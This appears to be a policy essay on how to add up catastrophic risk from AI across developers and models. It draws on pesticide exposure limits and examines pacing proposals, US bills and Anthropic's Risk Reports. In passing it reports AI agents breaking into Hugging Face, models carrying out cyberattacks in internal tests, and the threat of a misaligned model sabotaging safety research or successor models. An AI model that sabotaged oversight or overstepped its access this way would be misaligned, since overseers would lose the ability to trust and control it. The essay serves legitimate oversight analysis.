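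Whether a pause by one developer would help depends on how much safer that developer is than the others. Suppose five developers carry a combined yearly risk of 0.25%. A careful one contributes 0.01 percentage points and the other four contribute 0.06 each. If the careful developer stops, the total falls to 0.24%, unless its customers and staff move to the other four and make each of them riskier. An increase of just over 4% at each would cancel the benefit. If all five had started at 0.05 points, the other four would each have to become 25% riskier to cancel it. A developer that uses Anthropic's argument should therefore be able to show that it is much safer than its competitors.

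Critics at GovAI accepted that the collective action problem is real, but thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved others to act. A report in which a company admits the risk is unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not have that effect.

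But the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to add very expensive safeguards or stop. GovAI's writers had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

Their most pointed reply was that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued in October that the company's first attempt, a leaked draft bill, was much weaker than an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. A month later Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, published a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and legal limits on speed.

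### The pesticide risk cup

Under the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency can allow residues of a pesticide on food only if it is reasonably certain that people's combined exposure to the chemical, from food, drinking water and use around the home, will do no harm. Officials call the safe dose a "risk cup". Each approved use fills part of the cup, and when it is full, nobody can add a new use without giving up an old one.

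Suppose the safe daily dose of a pesticide is 100 units, and people already get 60 from food, 20 from water and 15 from garden sprays. A new use on cherries would add 10 and bring the total to 105, so the EPA has to refuse it. If the manufacturer stops selling the garden spray, the total with cherries is 90 and the EPA can approve it.

In this example, one manufacturer can decide what to give up. The law also requires the EPA to consider different chemicals together if they harm the body in the same way, and those chemicals may belong to competing companies. The first such group was the organophosphates, insecticides that block an enzyme the nervous system needs. The EPA added them up by converting each dose into an equivalent dose of one of them, methamidophos, so a milligram of a chemical twice as potent as methamidophos counted as two milligrams.

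The EPA completed that assessment in 2006, ten years after the law passed. By then manufacturers had given up many uses of organophosphates. In 2000, for instance, the makers of chlorpyrifos agreed to end nearly all its household uses, though farmers could still spray it on most crops.

The chlorpyrifos case also shows how hard it can be to decide who gets a share of the safe total. In 2020 the EPA proposed keeping the chemical on 11 crops in certain regions, after calculating that these uses would stay within the total. In 2021, after a court ordered it to act, it banned all food uses because their combined exposure was unsafe. Sugar beet growers and others sued, and in 2023 the Eighth Circuit overturned the ban because the EPA had not properly considered keeping the 11 crops. So even with an established method of adding up exposure, the allocation was still in dispute 27 years after Congress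 created the limit on total exposure.

### Ways to share a limit

The five developers in the hypothetical industry have the same problem. If the risks add up, only ten of their 25 models a year fit within a limit of 0.1%.

| Way of sharing | Result | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Each developer gets 0.02%, enough for two models | Small developers, even if they don't need their share |
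| First come, first served | The first ten models pass, and the allowance runs out in May | Whoever finishes testing first |
| Shares by use | A developer with half of all users gets 0.05%, enough for five models | Established companies |
| Shares by benefit | Officials choose the most useful models | Companies that are good at persuading officials |
| Tradable allowances | Each developer starts with 0.02% and can buy or sell | Rich companies, and those that can reduce risk cheaply |

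First come, first served seems the worst of these for safety, because a developer that spends an extra month on testing may find the allowance gone. The pesticide cup works partly this way, since approved uses take up room before new ones. But demand for insecticide doesn't usually depend on beating a competitor by a few weeks.

Trading gives developers a reason to reduce risk beyond what the law requires. If a developer lowers the risk of each of its five models to 0.002%, its total is 0.01%, or half its share. It can sell the other half to a competitor, which can then release a third model.

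But suppose the seller's estimate is wrong and its models still carry a risk of 0.01% each. The industry's recorded total would be exactly 0.1%, but its actual total would be 0.14%, including 0.01 percentage points added by the sale. American power stations have traded allowances for sulphur dioxide since 1995, but the law required them to install instruments that measure the gas leaving their chimneys, and no such instrument can measure the risk from an AI model.

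Trading could also concentrate the risk. One company could buy the entire allowance and use it on a single model with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, so a regulator would still want a separate limit for each model.

Published proposals for AI tend to ration things that are easier to count than risk. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) would ration the computation that companies use to make AI more capable. The simplest rule would count all of a company's work, but Westover and Sheffield prefer to exclude some kinds, such as safety research, so that companies can use their remaining computing power for them. Because companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their work, Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research go uncounted.

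A regulator could divide a computation allowance in any of the five ways in the table. It would have a much better chance of checking the amounts, but computation would be only a rough guide to risk, because two companies could use the same amount and have very different safeguards.

### Limiting how fast risk grows

Developers who can't agree on the size of the total risk might still agree to slow its growth. Amodei's plan would do this by requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one faster than people can keep up.

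No law yet requires the wait. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The delay might be short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". The delays would be short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecast, but this explanation doesn't depend much on it.

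A waiting period slows each developer but doesn't limit the number of developers. That may be enough for dangers that depend on the most capable model, because the frontier slows down if every developer does. But the total risk from accidents and other dangers that add up across models can still rise whenever a new developer joins.

A company's growth rate and its level of capability also need different limits. Suppose a leader scores 100 on some measure and a follower scores 80. If growth is capped at 10% a year and both grow at that rate, they reach 121 and about 97 after two years, and the follower never catches up. If both instead face a common ceiling of 110 in the first year and 121 in the second, the follower can catch up by reaching 121 too. The common ceiling is fairer to newcomers, but it allows more companies to build models at the limit.

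OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common ceilings in November 2026. Developers would commit not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. The main measure would be pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

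First, loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later, in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower, at 137 against 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

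A company could also easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period.

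In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reached a similar view two days before Kaplan. They would welcome a ceiling on loss but consider other ways of slowing development better. As one example of how a developer could game the ceiling, they describe a model trained without the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text poorly. But they think a numerical limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

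All of these are still proposals. Kaplan's extra measures would fix some weaknesses of loss, but each needs its own agreed test, and a company could try to do badly on those tests too.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them.

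The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting how fast risk grows. Under the draft, a federal testing body called CAISI could make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing their models. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them.

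The two Democrats and one Republican behind the bill released an outline on 19 November and asked for comments, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. The invented industry would release about 37 more models in that time.

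Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to check the model. This is per-model accounting overseen by an official. If officials checked each application only against a per-model limit, they could approve all 25 models in the example and allow a total risk of 0.25%.

An approval system would still make an industry-wide limit much easier to run. Every application would go through the same regulator, which could keep a running total and refuse the eleventh model. The SAFE draft's limits on growth would not produce such a total by themselves, since each company could stay within its own limit while the number of companies grew. A regulator with both powers could slow the most capable developers and limit the risk added by the rest.

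The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards and would also use independent checkers. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer might have to satisfy a state's limit as well as a federal one.

### Who could keep the account

A regulator is the obvious choice to do this accounting, because it can demand information from every developer and stop a release. Some regulators already receive part of the information they would need. The EU's AI Office receives Model Reports from companies that signed the Code of Practice, and California receives confidential summaries about internal use. But neither receives the same information from every developer in the world.

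For each model, including unreleased ones, the bookkeeper would need a risk estimate for each type of threat, the number of users, the state of the safeguards, and the date the developer plans to withdraw it. Before adding up the estimates, the bookkeeper would also need to know which models share weaknesses or could be more dangerous together.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some public figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. These would help a regulator enforce a limit on speed or computation, but they are much less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as its own risk assessors. An evaluator who worked with several companies could compare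 the companies' estimates.

Secrecy makes the public part of this accounting harder. METR's evaluators saw a lot of confidential evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative because publishing it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and disclose that these depended on hidden evidence.

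The bookkeeper could work the same way and publish only the industry's total. With so few developers, however, even a total can reveal secrets. If it rises from 0.060% to 0.072% after a week with only one release, every competitor learns the official estimate for that model. Publishing every three months would help, but the regulator would have to privately tell any developer that needs to know sooner whether there is room for its next model.

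Companies can choose to reveal some of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki, who conceded that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

American antitrust law is a bigger obstacle if the developers try to set the limit themselves. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to release fewer or weaker products could well be one. Good intentions are not much of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

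Companies have far more freedom to ask Congress for a limit and then obey it than to agree on one among themselves. Each company could also adopt a limit independently, as Pachocki suggested, but a court might still infer an agreement if the companies had first worked out the details together. That legal risk alone makes a government office a safer place for the account than an industry body.

### Objections to an industry-wide limit

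The most basic objection is that assessors disagree on the estimates. If one thinks each model carries a risk of 0.01% and another thinks 0.1%, a cumulative limit of 0.1% allows ten models by the first estimate and one by the second. METR reports significant uncertainty among both its own researchers and Anthropic's even on the narrower question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

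A regulator could respond by setting one method of estimation for everyone, much as the EPA converted pesticides into equivalent doses of methamidophos. If the method made every model look half as dangerous as it was, no company would have an unfair advantage, but the true total could be twice the limit. I think this is a partial answer at best, because the EPA could test its chemicals on animals and measure residues on fruit, whereas an AI regulator would be standardising guesses. Until the estimates improve, limits on speed or computation look more practical.

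Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed probability, because it depends on how developers build and protect their models. A regulator can still keep an account of the risk, but has to revise the entries whenever safeguards change.

Careless developers could also crowd out careful ones. Under first come, first served, one model with a risk of 0.08% leaves room for only two models at 0.01% each. Equal shares would prevent this, since the careless developer would be far over its 0.02%. But equal shares can't deal with open models already in circulation, which nobody can remove. If those account for 0.06%, the regulator has to either divide up the remaining 0.04% or exclude old models and admit that the true total is higher.

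A shared limit also removes much of Anthropic's reason for not acting alone. A developer that holds back a model doesn't lose customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards if the limit binds them both.

Another complaint is that a risk limit ignores benefits, so a model that helps to cure a disease is allowed no more risk than one that writes advertisements. The pesticide system considers benefits separately from the safety limit. Congress gave the EPA little discretion to weigh farmers' benefits against the safety of food, but the agency chose the 11 crops for chlorpyrifos partly because the chemical was especially valuable there. An AI regulator could likewise set the total risk limit on safety grounds and consider benefits when dividing it.

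Some AI models may reduce the risk from others, whereas one pesticide does not reduce the residues of another. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. If a model that repairs insecure software lowers the risk from cyberattacks by 0.02 points and adds 0.01 points of other risk, refusing it because there is no room under the industry's risk limit would make the world less safe. The regulator should be able to count such reductions in a model's favour, but only on strong evidence, because developers will claim that their models are good for defence.

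Foreign developers are harder to include. American residue limits apply to imported food, so growers in Chile and California share the same limit on total exposure. Congress could similarly require any company that sells AI services to Americans to share the limit on AI risk. This wouldn't cover foreign models that people download for free or that attackers use from abroad. If such models carried a risk of 0.08%, American developers could meet their 0.1% limit exactly and the public would still face a risk of about 0.18%.

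Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would seek to coordinate with China while keeping export controls. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think domestic limits would slow Chinese companies too, because those companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced research to steal. The size of the slowdown depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American work, and they would presumably rely on it less the longer the limits lasted.

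## Reading a published risk report for its unit

Anyone adding up the industry's total risk would have to rely on what developers publish, which is mostly system cards that each cover one release. Anthropic added a broader document in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced periodic Risk Reports. In the first, Anthropic set out to assess the risk from everything the company does, including models that only its staff use. That is much closer to cumulative accounting than a system card is, but a reader still has to check what each rating covers.

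### Which models a Risk Report has to cover

The current rules are in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July and was still listed as the latest version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Under these rules, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication.

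The report must cover every model public on that date. It must also cover any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those of the models in an earlier Risk Report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

This schedule can leave readers with old information. If one report has a coverage date of 30 January and the next comes out on 1 September, the newest report available in late August describes the company as it was seven months earlier. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, raised the concern that the schedule doesn't match model releases, but added that Anthropic publishes other information in between.

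The company must produce an extra analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, or if an internal model is found to pose significantly higher risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

Anthropic revised the first comparison in May. Under the February rule, it compared a new public model with the models in the most recent Risk Report. It now compares the new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. Suppose the company releases three models after a Risk Report, each 20% more capable than the last, and each system card analyses the relevant risks. The third model is 73% more capable than anything in the Risk Report, but only 20% more capable than the model before it. The February rule would probably have required an extra analysis,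 but the current rule might not. The next periodic report limits how long this can continue, because it is due within six months regardless of how much more capable each model is.

Once a Risk Report has covered an internal model, that model's risks no longer exceed those in "an earlier Risk Report". On a literal reading of the rule for internal models, Anthropic could therefore leave the model out of the next report even if staff still used it every day, unless they used it for fully autonomous research. Anthropic can include a previously covered model voluntarily, and leaving out one that staff use heavily would be hard to reconcile with its promise of candour.

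The duty to publish between reports has already caused a dispute. In April, Anthropic released a separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that covered whether the model might take harmful actions on its own. The post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company still failed to meet the February rule on public releases.

Anthropic may also analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. The policy doesn't define "similar". Grouping avoids a lot of repetition, but a reader needs to know whether the rating applies to each model or to the whole group, because the models' risks may add up.

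### What the two reports rate

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. The report is 186 pages long and has a coverage date of 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the ratings for two of the four threats got worse, though neither went above "low".

| Threat | Main models in February | Rating in February | Change in August |
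|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | Raised to "low", with Mythos 5 and Model 2 as the main models |
| Automated research | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low" | No increase, but less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 | "Very low but not negligible" | Raised after the company found a gap in its safeguards |
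| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | No increase |

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the summary of the February report gives all its ratings in words, without probabilities. It also doesn't specify a time period, so "very low" could refer to the next six months or to the models' whole time in use.

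"Absolute risk" also has different meanings in the policy and the February report. In the policy, it is the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards, whereas in the report it is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If there were five such developers, each with a remaining risk of 0.05%, and their risks added up, the absolute risk would be 0.05% by the policy's definition and about 0.25% by the report's.

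The report's definition is useful because it tests whether Anthropic's practices would be safe enough if everyone adopted them. But the result depends on the number of developers, which the definition doesn't specify. The February report also says it will discuss marginal risk, with other developers' models as the baseline. The summary gives only one rating for each threat and doesn't indicate which kind of risk the rating describes.

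The summary also does not combine the four threats. Anthropic wrote that the risk from each was low, and that its work so far therefore passed a cost-benefit test for society. Four low risks can add up to a moderate one, so the test should use the total.

Adding the sabotage risk to the others would be a mistake, however, because Anthropic measures it differently. The worry is that a model will tamper with safety research or later models and so make some other catastrophe more likely. Suppose that catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening, and there is a 1% chance of sabotage that would raise this by half, to 3%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 3%, or 2.01%, whereas adding the two risks would give 3%.

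A model's sabotage can also do damage after the model is retired, for example if it hid a flaw in its successor's training data. Whoever keeps the account has to decide which of the two models to count that risk against, so that it isn't counted twice.

### From "very low" to "low"

For the August report, Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment much more formally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), goes through it step by step. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations after safeguards, and divides misalignment into three kinds:

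- misalignment the company already knows about
- unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations
- unknown misalignment that appears only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss

For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists (p), times the harm to expect if it does (h), times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent (u). The total is

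R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

This measure is cumulative in principle. It adds up harm over every computation, so it should rise if the company runs more copies of a model or deploys a second model. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doesn't know how anyone could calculate the sum.

Anthropic describes the terms in words rather than numbers. For example, it considers harm from some kinds of misalignment "likely" to be prevented. If "likely" means a 60% chance, 40% of the harm remains, which is eight times as much as if it means 95%. Two careful readers who multiply several such terms could easily get totals that differ by a factor of a hundred.

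Anthropic concluded that its claims supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) instead attributed the change to cyberattacks that the company's models had carried out during internal tests. Those incidents may well have made people less confident, but the reason given in the passage Mowshowitz quotes is general uncertainty.

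Greater uncertainty can be a sound reason for a higher rating. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a risk is 0.01% and allows a 1% chance that it is 1%. The average risk is about 0.02%. If that 1% chance rises to 10%, the average rises to about 0.11%, although 0.01% is still the most likely figure. So when a rating goes up, readers should check whether the best guess has changed or only the confidence in it.

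The two ratings also cover slightly different threats. In February, the threat included innocent mistakes a model might make in high-stakes work. According to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He objects to this because much of the damage when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July was incidental. So the rating went up even though the definition of the threat had become narrower in this respect.

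The threshold for novel weapons changed too. In February it applied to models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May it has applied to models that could replace scarce specialists, and the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19. The new threshold covers a narrower kind of help but a wider range of harm, so the risk could have changed even if the rating didn't. Anthropic could make its ratings comparable by also rating the old models under each new definition.

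### A model that nobody plans to release

The August report includes two unreleased models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to use it widely. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it trains but doesn't intend to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

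An assessor who counted risk only for released models would leave out Model 2, even though it carries the usual internal risks of theft and sabotage. Model 2 could also affect the public indirectly if the data it generates helps train models that Anthropic releases.

Model 2 also shows how much the trigger for coverage depends on the choice of test. On Anthropic's index of general ability, it is only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, it scores 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Someone looking only at the general index might have decided that Model 2 was not a significant step, but the second test seems much more relevant to sabotage and automated research.

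### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. It first released models with this protection in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its contractors' 133 million exchanges with the models, The Next Web reported. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August and revised its February conclusion about known weapons.

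In February, the company had listed real-time classifiers among its protections and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". That rating depended on an assumption about safeguards that had already been false for nine months for part of the company's own use.

To revise the estimate properly, an assessor would need to know what share of all exchanges took place without the classifiers, not just how many, and have some evidence of what the contractors asked. Suppose the classifiers cut the risk from each exchange to a tenth, and every exchange would otherwise be equally risky. If 2% of exchanges took place without classifiers, the total risk is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10, or 1.18 times what the company had assumed. If the share was 20%, the total is 2.8 times what it had assumed. But contractors are probably much less likely than anonymous customers to seek a weapon, partly because the company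 knows who they are.

Anyone adding up risk over time must therefore be able to correct earlier entries, as a company does when it restates its accounts. Restoring the classifiers in April reduced the risk only from then on.

A report on the company's safeguards as of 15 July could have omitted the gap, because it had closed by then. Anthropic's policy guards against this by requiring each Risk Report to describe any noteworthy departure, even a temporary one, from the safeguards in the previous report. This is one of the policy's best features for cumulative accounting because it covers what happened between reports, though it relies on the company noticing the problem. Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures alarming but gave Anthropic credit for publishing things it could have kept private.

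### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed parts of both reports. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR had access to some unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support this rating. The rating may still have been right, but readers can't rely on it when adding up a total. The review doesn't cover the more capable Mythos Preview, which came out in April.

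In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section of the August report for METR. The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed passages from it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

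Reviewers can't easily spot a missing safeguard this way, although they can find weak arguments. The February report described the classifiers, but even a close reader could not have known from it that the classifiers were off for contractors. A reviewer would have needed logs or access to the systems to find that out.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, observed or expected, that is probably due to AI's own contribution. If better methods and more computation normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one and produce an 81-fold gain. In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold but was less confident than before. According to ai.rud.is, the company's best tests had stopped being informative because models were scoring too well on them. In its November review,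 METR concluded that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The mid-August verdict therefore lasted less than three months, although the next Risk Report was not due until mid-February.

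The threshold also mixes two units. A doubling of the rate of progress describes a company or an industry, but the policy labels individual models "highly capable" when they cross the threshold. Several commitments depend on that label, including outside review of heavily redacted reports and the promises about competitors. If the company crosses the threshold because of models it hasn't built yet, it isn't clear which of its current models is highly capable. Anthropic should settle this before its next report, since otherwise it could acknowledge meeting the threshold without accepting the duties that follow.

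### What other developers count

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to new or changed deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold not covered by existing safeguards. These can include important agents that only the company's own staff use. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews the safety case before releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level". For advanced AI research abilities, it also reviews large-scale internal use.

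| | Anthropic's Risk Reports | OpenAI's framework | Google DeepMind's framework | A typical system card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | All public models and some internal ones on a given date | One new or changed deployment | One model that reaches a critical level | One release |
| Internal use | Covered above a certain level of risk | Covered for important agents | Covered for advanced AI research abilities | Varies |
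| Period | Not stated in the February summary | None | None | None |
| Form of the result | A rating in words for each threat | A capability level for each threat | A capability level for each threat | Test results and often a capability level |
| Total across models | Not in the February summary | No | No | No |

OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, for example, covers no stated period or number of models.

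Even without numbers, a periodic report has an advantage over system cards, because a developer can't leave out a public model by deciding that it isn't a frontier model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and it had no equivalent of a Risk Report that would have had to include the model. But system cards arrive with the model, when people can still argue for holding it back.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, a unit that none of the companies uses. Because it covers four companies over fixed dates, it is much closer to an industry-wide account, although it covers only one threat and only internal use. Multiplying a monthly risk by twelve to get a yearly one would be reasonable only if nothing important changed, and Anthropic introduced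 Mythos Preview just weeks after the period ended.

### Questions for any risk report

- Which internal models does it cover, and could a model drop out while staff still use it? Under a literal reading of Anthropic's rules, Model 2 could.
- How old is the information, and what has the developer released since? A Risk Report can be seven months out of date before the next one replaces it.
- Does a rating apply to each model or to the whole group? Anthropic can group similar models without giving a total.
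- What period does the rating cover, and what probability does the wording stand for? The February summary answers neither question.
- Does "absolute risk" mean one company's risk or the industry's? Anthropic has used the term for both.
- Has the developer combined the threats, and do any of them work by making another more likely? Simply adding sabotage to the other risks would give the wrong total.
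- If a rating changed, did the estimate, the confidence or the definition change? All three could affect a comparison of Anthropic's misalignment ratings.
- Were the safeguards working for every group of users throughout the period, and who checked? For eleven months, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover its contractors.
- What could outside reviewers see? METR's October reviewers had only the report itself.
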